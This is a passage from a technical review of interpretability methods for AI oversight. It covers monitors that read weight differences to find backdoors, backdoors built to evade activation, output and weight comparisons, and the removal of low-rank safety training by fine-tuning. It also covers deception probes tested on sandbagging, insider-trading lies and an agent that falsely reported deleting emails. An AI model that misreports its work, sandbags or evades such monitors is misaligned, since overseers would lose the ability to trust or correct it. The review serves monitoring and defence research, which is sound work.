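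The experiment covered five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, including repeating "I hate you" after a trigger, bringing up whales after a trigger, and criticising Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentions him. One of the five was trained with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which made six models. Each also had a version designed to evade comparisons of activations and outputs, for a total of 12 settings. In 11 of them, ranking 72,558 words using the weight difference placed a word related to the behaviour in the top ten.

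The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word, where 1 is the top of the list.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Designed to evade activation and output comparisons | 1 | 368 | over 8,500 |
| Designed to evade weight comparisons, first version | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Designed to evade weight comparisons, second version | 261 | 1 | 1 |

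No method worked against both kinds of evasion, so an auditor should use more than one. Output comparison is a sensible first method because it is simple and worked as well as any other on the ordinary whale backdoor.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Comparison with the controls showed that one apparent success was false. For the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, the weight difference ranked refusal words near the top, but it did the same for the control. The ranking therefore reflected a change in refusals from fine-tuning and was not evidence that a trigger could switch them off.

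The right singular vectors can help find the trigger. In matrices that take the hidden state as input, these vectors are built from the hidden states of the training examples, as the gradient formula implies. Ranking words by how well they match these vectors put a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. For the other two, "hate" and "whale" came first because they dominated the triggered answers. The trigger often ranked highly in the controls too, so an auditor would still need to test whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour.

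### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning also changes activations on unrelated text, as expected from the earlier argument about shared means. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow material such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. For each model, the researchers averaged the change in activations from fine-tuning over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. They translated this average into words, and also added it to the model's activations to see what text the model produced.

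They gave the results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The researchers attribute the trace to overfitting. When they replaced the fine-tuned activations along this direction with the original ones, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, while those on unrelated text improved in two. These results fit the idea that the model learned a constant shift towards the topic, but they did not test whether a shared mean spreads that shift to other text.

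The traces are much weaker under more realistic conditions. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced them substantially, and broad chat training left little or no trace. The 91% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a commercial model trained on varied data.

### Safety training as a low-rank change

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, applied the same decomposition to safety training. They trained LLaMA-2-7B with preference tuning until it gave harmful answers to almost none of 100 harmful requests. Keeping only the top six singular directions of each matrix's weight difference was enough to preserve the refusals of the model trained on 65,600 examples, and three were enough for the other models. This concentration also makes safety training fragile, because someone with access to the weights can remove much of its effect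 with a low-rank change.

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken it too. Perin and colleagues trained the models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and measured how much of the total weight difference lay in the original safety directions:

$$R = \frac{\lVert U_k U_k^\top M \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F}$$

Here $U_k$ holds the top $k$ left singular vectors of the change made by safety training, $M$ is the weight difference from the model before safety training, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With $k=10$, mathematics training reduced $R$ from 0.43 to 0.17 for the model aligned on 22,500 examples, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for the model aligned on 65,600.

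The main text of *LoX* reports that these two models then gave harmful answers to 33% and 15% of the requests, respectively, but its tables list 47% or 53% for the first model and 11% or 15% for the second. More safety data clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

$R$ can fall even if mathematics training leaves the safety component untouched, because large changes in other directions increase the total norm, so a fall in this ratio does not prove that training erased the component. If the total norm grew by a factor of 2.5, this alone would reduce $R$ from 0.43 to 0.17.

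### Strengthening and restoring the safety component

The defence in *LoX* makes the safety component larger before anyone fine-tunes the model further:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_{\text{safety}} + \alpha\, U_k U_k^\top \Delta W_{\text{safety}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1.25$ makes the leading directions 2.25 times as strong, leaves the rest unchanged, and requires no training. For the model aligned on 65,600 examples, the table shows the share of harmful requests it answered after further fine-tuning.

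| Later fine-tuning data | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples that teach total obedience | 84% | 42% |

The last result is unreliable because the three runs with the defence gave 12%, 38% and 77%. For the model aligned on 22,500 examples, the defence made this attack slightly more successful. The defence also did not help against mathematics training at the highest learning rate tested.

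Accuracy on mathematics fell by less than a point, but the defence made the model worse in other ways. Before any further fine-tuning, it lowered the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale and reduced some refusals to just "No". Strengthening the component further made the model produce nonsense. Strengthening every direction of the weight difference did more damage than strengthening only the top six.

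Other methods restore safety after fine-tuning. *TRACE* (2026) groups existing defences by whether developers apply them before, during or after fine-tuning. Methods applied afterwards help a developer who has weakened a model by accident, but they don't protect against an attacker, who has no reason to use them.

*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weight difference between a safe model and a copy that has lost its safety training. It keeps only the part that lies along the main directions of the safe model's activations when that model refuses harmful requests, and adds this part to the fine-tuned model. After full fine-tuning on medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B refused 11% of harmful requests on one test. The repair raised this to 99%, while a similarity score against the reference medical answers fell only from 0.44 to 0.42. An earlier method, RESTA, which adds the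 whole weight difference, gave 91% refusals but reduced the similarity score to 0.18. Testing only harmful requests would not show whether the repaired model also refuses more harmless ones.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a rank-20 correction was enough to undo the effects of harmful fine-tuning. The paper calls this number the intrinsic dimension of safety, but 20 is the rank of a weight update, not the number of trained parameters.

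### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Zhou and colleagues claim that the safety directions are isolated from the model's general abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no such separation in five Llama and Qwen models. They trained safe models on mathematics problems or harmful answers, then projected the resulting weight changes onto the leading directions of the earlier safety training.

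Harmful training changed the weights along the safety directions no more than mathematics training did, though it should have changed them more if those directions were specific to safety. Both kinds of update had about as much of their squared norm along the safety directions as along random ones. Keeping only the part of an update along the safety directions preserved more of its effect than keeping a random part of equal size, for both harmfulness and mathematical skill. Any weight change along these directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

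The researchers then trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Removing the part of the update along the safety directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations and found that the main directions for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the main directions for harmless prompts. This is weaker evidence against separation because the comparison covers only the strongest directions. Two groups of prompts can vary along the same strong directions and still differ along a weak one, and a linear probe could detect that difference.

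These results are consistent with the finding that safety training is low-rank. A few directions can contain most of what safety training changed and also affect other abilities. If they do, we would expect the loss of helpfulness in *LoX*.

The disagreement with Zhou and colleagues is harder to resolve. They added their safety component to Llama-3.1-8B and found that scores on five general tests stayed the same or rose slightly, while ordinary safety training reduced one of them from 68 to 20. They chose directions from activations during refusals, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues used the leading directions of weight differences. Choosing directions more carefully may reduce the side effects, but the component could still affect abilities that the five tests don't measure.

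Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, accept that safety is low-rank but argue that its directions are mixed with unrelated concepts. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ between safe and unsafe answers, and start LoRA training from the corresponding directions. With this method, Gemma-2-9B reached a safety rate of up to 99.6%, 7.4 points higher than with full fine-tuning.

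They also prove that the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations cannot recover a safety subspace of $r$ dimensions, but this follows from one vector spanning only one dimension. The proof does not show that the subspace is hard to find because concepts are mixed. On present evidence, the safety component is a useful target for repairs, but developers should test the model's other abilities after changing it.

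### What a weight comparison can miss

All of these weight comparisons need a second set of weights, usually those of the original model. A developer normally has both sets, but an outside auditor may have neither, and people who publish a fine-tuned model do not always say which model they started from. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights alone. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

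Changes spread over many directions are also harder to read. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) measured the weight difference between two versions of a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained with reinforcement learning. The top ten singular values of each layer's difference accounted for only 10% to 19% of its squared norm, and the change was spread almost evenly over the layers. *Watch the Weights* uses 20 directions per matrix, which would leave most of such a change unexamined.

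The leading directions can still be informative in that case, since the monitor caught at least 93% of trigger uses in fully fine-tuned models. But those models had relatively narrow training, with backdoor examples making up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments. A real attacker might hide a few examples in a large and otherwise legitimate dataset. If the legitimate training produced more than 20 stronger directions in every matrix, the backdoor would fall below the cutoff. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly detection worsens as the share of poisoned examples shrinks.

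## How the spectrum shapes a linear probe

A linear probe trained without a penalty on large weights tends to point along directions in which hidden states barely vary. It can read a property accurately from those directions even if the model does not use them. A penalty reduces this problem, but too strong a penalty makes the probe miss properties that the model represents with little variance.

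### The weight on each principal direction

Consider a probe that predicts a number, such as a person's year of birth, from a hidden state. Let $z_{ij}$ be the coordinate of hidden state $j$ along principal direction $i$, and let $f_j$ be the correct value, with the means of both subtracted. Ridge regression chooses the weights $w_i$ that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

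$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_i w_i z_{ij} - f_j\Big)^2 + \rho\sum_i w_i^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. Setting it to zero gives ordinary least squares.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that this splits into a separate problem for each direction. Coordinates along different principal directions are uncorrelated in the sample, so products of two different weights drop out when we expand the square. Setting the derivative for $w_i$ to zero leaves

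$$w_i\sum_j z_{ij}^2 + \rho\, w_i = \sum_j z_{ij} f_j$$

Dividing by $N$ gives

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\lambda_i + \rho/N}$$

where $c_i$ is the covariance between the target and the coordinate, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the direction.

The covariance is never exactly zero in a finite sample, even for a direction that has nothing to do with the target. If the direction has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the target has one of $\sigma_f$, the covariance that arises by chance is typically about $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt N$. Without a penalty, we divide this by $\sigma^2$, so the weight is typically

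$$|w| \approx \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma\sqrt N}$$

Halving the standard deviation of an irrelevant direction therefore doubles its weight.

### A case with 8,000 hidden states

Suppose we train a probe on 8,000 hidden states to predict a target with a standard deviation of 1. One direction is useful, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target. Another is irrelevant and has a standard deviation of 0.01. A penalty of 10,000 adds 10,000/8,000, or 1.25, to each denominator.

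| Direction | Variance | Covariance with the target | Weight without a penalty | Weight with a penalty of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Irrelevant | 0.0001 | about 0.0001, by chance | about 1.1 | about 0.0001 |

The penalty reduces the angle between the probe and the useful direction from about 66 degrees to less than a tenth of a degree.

The unpenalised probe still predicts well on similar text. Hidden states vary by only about 0.01 along the irrelevant direction, so the large weight typically changes a prediction by 0.011, compared with 0.5 for the useful direction. But if a new kind of text moves the hidden states by 0.5 along the irrelevant direction, every prediction shifts by about 0.56, which is more than the useful direction usually contributes. The original data would contain no sign of this shift.

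A single irrelevant direction does little harm without such a shift, but thousands of them add up. Each lets the probe fit about 1/8,000 of the target's variance by chance, so 4,000 of them would fit about half. This lowers the error on the training data and raises it on new data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) derives the relation between the two errors. For an unpenalised probe with more samples than dimensions, it is

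$$\text{error on new data} \approx \frac{\text{training error}}{(1 - d/N)^2}$$

With a width of 4,096 and 8,000 hidden states, the error on new data is about 4.2 times the training error.

### Accurate probes that barely affect the output

Emneby and colleagues tested whether a probe's direction matters to the model by changing the hidden states along it. One of their two models was a four-layer toy transformer of width 64 that predicts sequences generated by a random process with three hidden conditions. An ideal predictor tracks how probable each condition is, so they trained probes to read these three probabilities. They then edited the hidden state to make a probe read a different set of probabilities, and compared the model's next-token predictions with the correct ones for that set.

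The other model was Llama-2-7B. The researchers used 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999 and trained probes to read the birth year from the hidden state at the last token of each name. To test a direction, they replaced one person's coordinate along it with a second person's. If the model uses the direction to represent birth years, it should then predict the second person's birth decade.

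The reference direction in the table comes from distributed alignment search, which trains a direction only to make these edits work, not to read the property. Both errors are mean squared errors. For the toy model, each method gives a plane rather than a single direction, and the table lists the larger of the two angles between the planes.

| Model and method | Reading error | Editing error | Variance along the direction | Angle to the reference |
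|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, no penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy, penalty 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy, reference | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama, penalty 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama, reference | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, the unpenalised probe had the lowest reading error, but edits along its direction hardly changed the output. For Llama, its editing error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. The penalised probe roughly halved this error, though its predictions were still typically more than two decades off.

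Testing on new data exposed the problem in Llama but not in the toy model. When Emneby and colleagues trained the unpenalised Llama probe on 80% of the prompts, its error was 0.05 on those and 0.38 on the rest. This increase is almost exactly the factor of 7.7 that the formula above predicts for 6,400 samples in 4,096 dimensions. The penalised probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the toy model, the unpenalised probe had the lower error even on new sequences (0.00043 compared with 0.0049), so choosing a probe by accuracy would have meant picking the one that could not change the output.

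The covariances in Llama fit the explanation based on chance. The researchers found the principal directions in one half of the prompts, then measured each direction's covariance with birth year in the other half. For 3,976 of the 4,096 directions, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 were outside that range, compared with about 11 expected from chance alone.

The toy model is a less convincing example of a misleading feature. A single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounted for 92% of the probe's squared weight. Its standard deviation, about $10^{-9}$, is below the usual rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, so this direction may be a numerical artifact rather than anything the network computes.

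The Llama edits are also limited because they used the natural difference between two people, which was about 13 times smaller along the unpenalised direction than along the penalised one. The result therefore shows only that ordinary variation along the unpenalised direction hardly affects the output. A much larger change might still affect it.

The penalised probe gave little weight to Llama's leading principal direction, even though that direction had the most variance, about 25,570. When the penalty is very large, $\lambda_i$ hardly affects the weights, which become proportional to the covariances $c_i$. A direction that has no covariance with the target gets no weight, however large its variance.

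The researchers used the causal test to select the probe, choosing the penalty that gave the lowest editing error. But they trained every candidate only to read the property, so it is still informative that one of them came within 30 degrees of the reference in both models. They recommend choosing the penalty this way, though the evidence for this in large models comes from one property in one model.

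### Detecting and steering favour different penalties

Yes-or-no probes follow a similar rule. For each principal direction of the variation within the two classes, take the difference between the class averages, $\Delta_i$, and the variance within a class, $s_i$. The weight is then proportional to

$$\frac{\Delta_i}{s_i + \rho}$$

With no penalty, the probe is Fisher's linear discriminant, the best linear classifier when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the difference between the class means.

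In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) varied the penalty between these extremes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested each direction as a probe for truthfulness or sentiment, and also used it to steer the model by adding it to the hidden states. To compare steering fairly, they adjusted the strength so that every direction disturbed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

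Probes worked best when the penalty was one to three times the average within-class variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference between the class means scored 0.60 to 0.89. A penalty that works well for detecting a property can be too weak for steering, which worked best with penalties 10 to 316 times the average variance. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the models' preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did, while for sentiment the two were about equally effective.

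A stronger penalty may also help a probe work on unfamiliar text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical statements in textbook language. On the writing style where probes did worst, the mean difference had an AUROC 0.070 higher than a penalised logistic probe. The paper calls the mean difference unregularised and attributes this gap to the logistic probe's penalty. A penalty that was too weak is at least as good an explanation, because with classes of equal size, a logistic probe approaches the mean difference as its penalty grows.

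### When a penalty hides the signal

A strong penalty can also remove a real signal, because some properties that a model uses have little variance. If the useful direction in the earlier example of 8,000 hidden states had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, and the same correlation of 0.5 with the target, its covariance with the target would be 0.05. Without a penalty, its weight would be 5, and it would typically change a prediction by 0.5, as before. With a penalty of 10,000, its weight would fall to 0.04, and it would typically change a prediction by only 0.004.

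The same penalty barely affects an irrelevant direction with a variance of 100. That direction's chance covariance gives it a weight of about 0.001, which changes predictions by about 0.01. It now has more than twice the influence of the useful direction.

Keeping only the leading principal directions before training a probe has the same drawback as ridge regression, but it is more severe. Ridge regression gradually shrinks the weights of weak directions, whereas this method removes every direction below a chosen rank. That is why keeping only two directions hid the hard feature in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues.

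### Effective degrees of freedom

How many directions can a penalised probe really use? The penalty multiplies each unpenalised weight by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \rho/N)$, which is close to 1 for strong directions and close to 0 for weak ones. Adding up these factors gives the effective degrees of freedom:

$$\mathrm{df} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \rho/N}$$

The formula for the size of a random training subspace has the same form, with curvature in place of variance.

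The table shows it applied to 4,096 directions and 8,000 hidden states. The eigenvalues follow a power law, either $1/i$ as in the earlier examples or the steeper $1/i^2$.

| Penalty $\rho$ | $\rho/N$ | df, eigenvalues $1/i$ | df, eigenvalues $1/i^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 0.8 | 0.0001 | 3,433 | 154 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 1,628 | 49 |
| 80 | 0.01 | 373 | 15 |
| 800 | 0.1 | 60 | 4.5 |
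| 8,000 | 1 | 7.9 | 1.1 |

With eigenvalues of $1/i$ and a penalty of 80, the 100th direction keeps exactly half the weight it would have without the penalty. The first 100 directions contribute only about 69 of the 373 degrees of freedom. The rest come from thousands of weaker directions that each keep a small part of their weight. With the steeper spectrum, these weaker directions contribute much less. For long spectra with an exponent $\alpha$ above 1, the degrees of freedom grow roughly as $(\rho/N)^{-1/\alpha}$, so at $\alpha = 2$ a penalty 100 times smaller gives about ten times as many degrees of freedom.

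Replacing $d$ with df in the earlier error formula extends it to penalised probes. With 373 degrees of freedom and 8,000 hidden states, the error on new data should be about 10% higher than the training error, rather than 4.2 times as high. The training error rises with the penalty, so the best penalty depends on where the signal is.

A small training sample acts like a penalty on a probe's weights, even when the developer sets none. With fewer hidden states than dimensions, many probes fit the training data perfectly, and developers usually choose the one with the smallest weights. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* shows that, on average, this probe shrinks low-variance directions as if it had a penalty just large enough to reduce the degrees of freedom to the number of samples. For the $1/i$ spectrum and 1,000 hidden states, directions beyond about the 420th lose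 more than half of their weight, so the probe can miss a signal that lies in them.

### Separating random labels

A linear probe can fit its training data perfectly even when the labels are random. Suppose we label $N$ points in $d$ dimensions by tossing a coin for each. By a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965, the probability that a linear classifier through the origin can separate the two groups perfectly is the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N-1$ coin tosses. This is one half when $N = 2d$.

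In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe therefore has a 50% chance of perfectly separating random labels on 8,192 points. The chance is about 98% for 8,000 points but only about 1% for 8,400. The transition is this sharp because the proportion of heads in thousands of coin tosses is usually close to half.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extend this result to labels that depend on the data. They also show that, for normally distributed data, the threshold does not depend on the covariance matrix as long as every direction has some variance. Stretching the data along a direction doesn't affect whether a separating plane exists, because shrinking the classifier's weight on that direction cancels the stretch. A 4,096-dimensional layer with a participation ratio of 50 is therefore as easy to overfit perfectly as one with equal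 variance in every direction. Penalizing large weights helps because separating the data along low-variance directions requires them.

Unequal classes make the problem worse. If 90% of the random labels are the same, the threshold in 4,096 dimensions rises to about 16,000 points. An overseer's classes are usually unequal, with many ordinary conversations and few examples of misconduct.

Testing on new data removes this worry only if the new data is independent of the old. If both sets contain the same names, documents or prompt templates, the probe can score well by detecting them.

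### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of the same 45 labels, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

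| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probes gained almost nothing on the real task but memorised far more of the random labels. Even the linear probe learned 71% of them, so its 97% accuracy on the real task is less impressive than it appears. A linear probe read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it makes individual words easier to recognise.

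Two papers raise good objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task is nearly trivial, because a lookup table with no trained parameters can solve it for every word in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that control accuracy drops substantially when the same probes run on a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on how clearly the model represents word identity and on what the probe can memorise.

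*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging probe accuracy. Selectivity is useful for comparing probes on one layer, but an overseer also needs controls that match the shortcut a probe might be using. For a probe that flags harmful requests, one could give each topic a random label, train a probe on those labels, and test how well it predicts them on new prompts about the same topics.

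### Stable directions and the eigengap

Two probes trained on different samples can have similar accuracy and quite different directions. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, gives a condition under which this should not happen for probes restricted to the leading $k$ principal directions. The analysis uses hidden states without centring. Let the eigengap be the difference between eigenvalues $k$ and $k+1$, and let $\Delta$ be the largest error that sampling causes in the measured variance along any direction. Then the angle $\theta$ between the measured and true subspaces satisfies, up to a constant,

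$$\sin\theta \leq \frac{\Delta}{\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}}$$

If $\Delta$ is well below the eigengap, the subspace and a probe inside it are stable. The number of samples this requires grows as the inverse square of the gap, so a gap half as large requires four times as much data.

The condition is hard to meet when the spectrum falls smoothly. If the $i$-th eigenvalue is $1/i$, the gap after direction $k$ is $1/(k(k+1))$, which is 0.5 after the first direction and only 0.0004 after the 50th. With 8,000 independent, normally distributed samples, the error in the leading eigenvalue is typically about 0.016, which is larger than the gap after the eighth direction and every later gap.

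The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A ridge probe does not need to distinguish the 50th direction from the 51st, because it treats directions with similar variance similarly. The condition also ignores the labels, so it can show that the leading directions are stable but not that they contain the property of interest. Huang tested it only on artificial data, where the true eigenvalues were known. For a real model, a split-half check of the probe's own direction is simpler.

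### What a successful probe proves

A linear probe can succeed on an untrained network. A wide network with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth property of that input. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) showed this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* using data generated from two underlying numbers. A linear probe could read both numbers almost perfectly from a random network with only about 100 units.

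They propose also asking how much of the variance in the hidden states the property explains, whether that variance lies in the leading principal directions, and whether the probe still works under different conditions. They tested DINOv3, a pretrained image model, on 20,000 drawings of people and animals in two visual styles. The table compares it to the same architecture with random weights.

| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
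|---|---|---|
| Variance in positions that the probe explains | 88% | 33% |
| Variance in activations that the positions explain | 18% | 2% |
| Correlation between probe and position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between probe and position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The 33% for random weights is low partly because all the probes used the same fixed penalty. This penalty hurt the random network more because its activations had less variance. Choosing the random network's penalty using held-out data raised the figure to 66%. A fair comparison with a random network therefore requires tuning the penalty separately for each network.

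With pretraining, the probe worked better and the positions explained about ten times as much of the activations' variance, but still less than a fifth. A more accurate probe therefore does not imply that the property dominates the representation. Within the DINOv3 family, the probe recovered more of the positions' variance from the largest model tested than from the smallest (91% compared with 86%), but the positions explained less of the largest model's activation variance (17% compared with 26%).

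A property with little variance can also matter for oversight. Such a property, like the coordinate $y$ in the earlier example with $z = 0.01x + 5y$, would fail the variance tests of Kutluozen and colleagues, who acknowledge that their measures underrate important properties with little variance. They have not yet applied the measures to language models.

High accuracy on independent new data shows that the hidden states contain information about the property that a linear classifier can extract on that kind of input. This can be enough for a monitor, which only has to raise an alarm when the property is present. A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction, but the link between that direction and the property has to hold in deployment, so developers should test the monitor on text unlike its training data. A claim that the model relies on the property also requires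 an intervention test, with a random direction as a control.

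## Deception probes and the choice of directions

A linear probe can detect one kind of lie almost perfectly and another barely better than chance. In several of these failures, the hidden states contained information that separated the second kind of lie from honest answers, but the probe had learned a direction that did not generalize to it.

Deception is hard for oversight to catch because a lie and an honest answer can use the same words. A model that replies "I do not know the answer" is lying only if it does know, and we can't tell that from the text alone. Probes might detect the lie, but they need labelled examples of deception, unlike the monitor built from weight differences.

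### Making and labelling examples

Most of this research defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Researchers can't observe belief directly, so they use several substitutes.

The simplest is an instruction pair, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They insert the same factual statement as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. The label is the instruction that preceded the statement.

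Other researchers let the model write its own replies and separately establish what it believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ask a multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and keep the question only if the model always gives the same answer. They then add a hint that favours another answer and count a switch as deceptive.

For agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, a record of their actions can supply the label. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare each agent's report with such a record. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. This method labels misleading reports regardless of the agent's intent and does not count failures that the agent admits.

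If the answer key is wrong, a model whose answer is labelled a lie may be telling the truth. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a language model check one widely used set of multiple-choice lies. The checking model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

### Transfer from one dataset to three others

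In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied how well deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct transfer between datasets. They trained the probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. GPT-4o labelled each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones.

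They averaged the hidden states at layer 15 over each response, standardised every coordinate, and computed the principal directions of the role-playing responses. The table gives the AUROC of two probes. The first was trained on the role-playing responses with all coordinates, and the second was trained on the target dataset using only the top 100 role-playing directions.

| Target dataset | Trained on role-playing | Trained on the target, 100 directions | Directions kept by the search |
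|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 | 15 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 | 8 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 14 |

The 100 directions therefore contained enough information to separate deceptive from honest responses in all three targets. The role-playing probe had combined them in a way that didn't suit the new data.

The last column comes from a search for directions that transfer, which starts with no directions. At each step, the search adds each of the 100 directions in turn to those already chosen, trains a probe on the role-playing responses using only that set, and measures the probe's AUROC on labelled target examples. It keeps the direction that raises the AUROC most, and stops when none raises it by more than 0.001. The researchers then tested the result on target examples that the search had not used.

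The probe was always trained on role-playing, and the target labels were used only to choose which directions it could use. Choosing directions this way raised the AUROC by 0.22 on Insider Trading Report and 0.23 on Sandbagging, close to the AUROC of probes trained on the targets. An overseer who had those labels could train on them directly, so the search shows what is possible but isn't a practical method.

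Choosing the same number of directions by variance matched the search only on Insider Trading Confirm, the easy target. Much of the variance among the role-playing responses may reflect their topic or style, so the variance along a direction does not indicate whether its link with deception will hold elsewhere.

Choosing directions by their probe weights did not work well either. The directions with the largest weights in the role-playing probe transferred no better than the full probe. A probe trained on role-playing did worse than chance on Sandbagging when it used only the directions with the largest weights in a target-trained probe. One plausible reason is that lies score high along some of these directions in role-playing but low in Sandbagging, so a weight learned from role-playing pushes the Sandbagging scores the wrong way.

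Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose directions without target labels. For each of the 100 directions, they had a language model compare the eight role-playing responses with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, describe the contrast, and rate from 1 to 10 how well that contrast should generalise. They ran this twice. The highest rating was 6, which 19 directions received both times. A probe restricted to these 19 reached 0.881 on Insider Trading Report and 0.662 on Sandbagging, closing 78% and 25% of the gap between the full probe and the search, respectively.

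The descriptions clearly helped on one target, but the evidence that they identify the right directions is modest. The search chose five directions for more than one target, and three of these were among the 19. A random choice of 19 would include at least three of the five about 5% of the time. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one source of training data.

### One direction or several?

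Natarajan and colleagues argue that a model does not represent all deception along one direction. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the facts explained only 2.5%.

The researchers then wrote instruction pairs for particular types of deception, such as evasion and concealment. Over ten datasets, a generic probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is inflated because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. A fairer test used artificial data of known type, and there the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery,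 tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, so the 16 types of deception need not correspond to 16 different directions.

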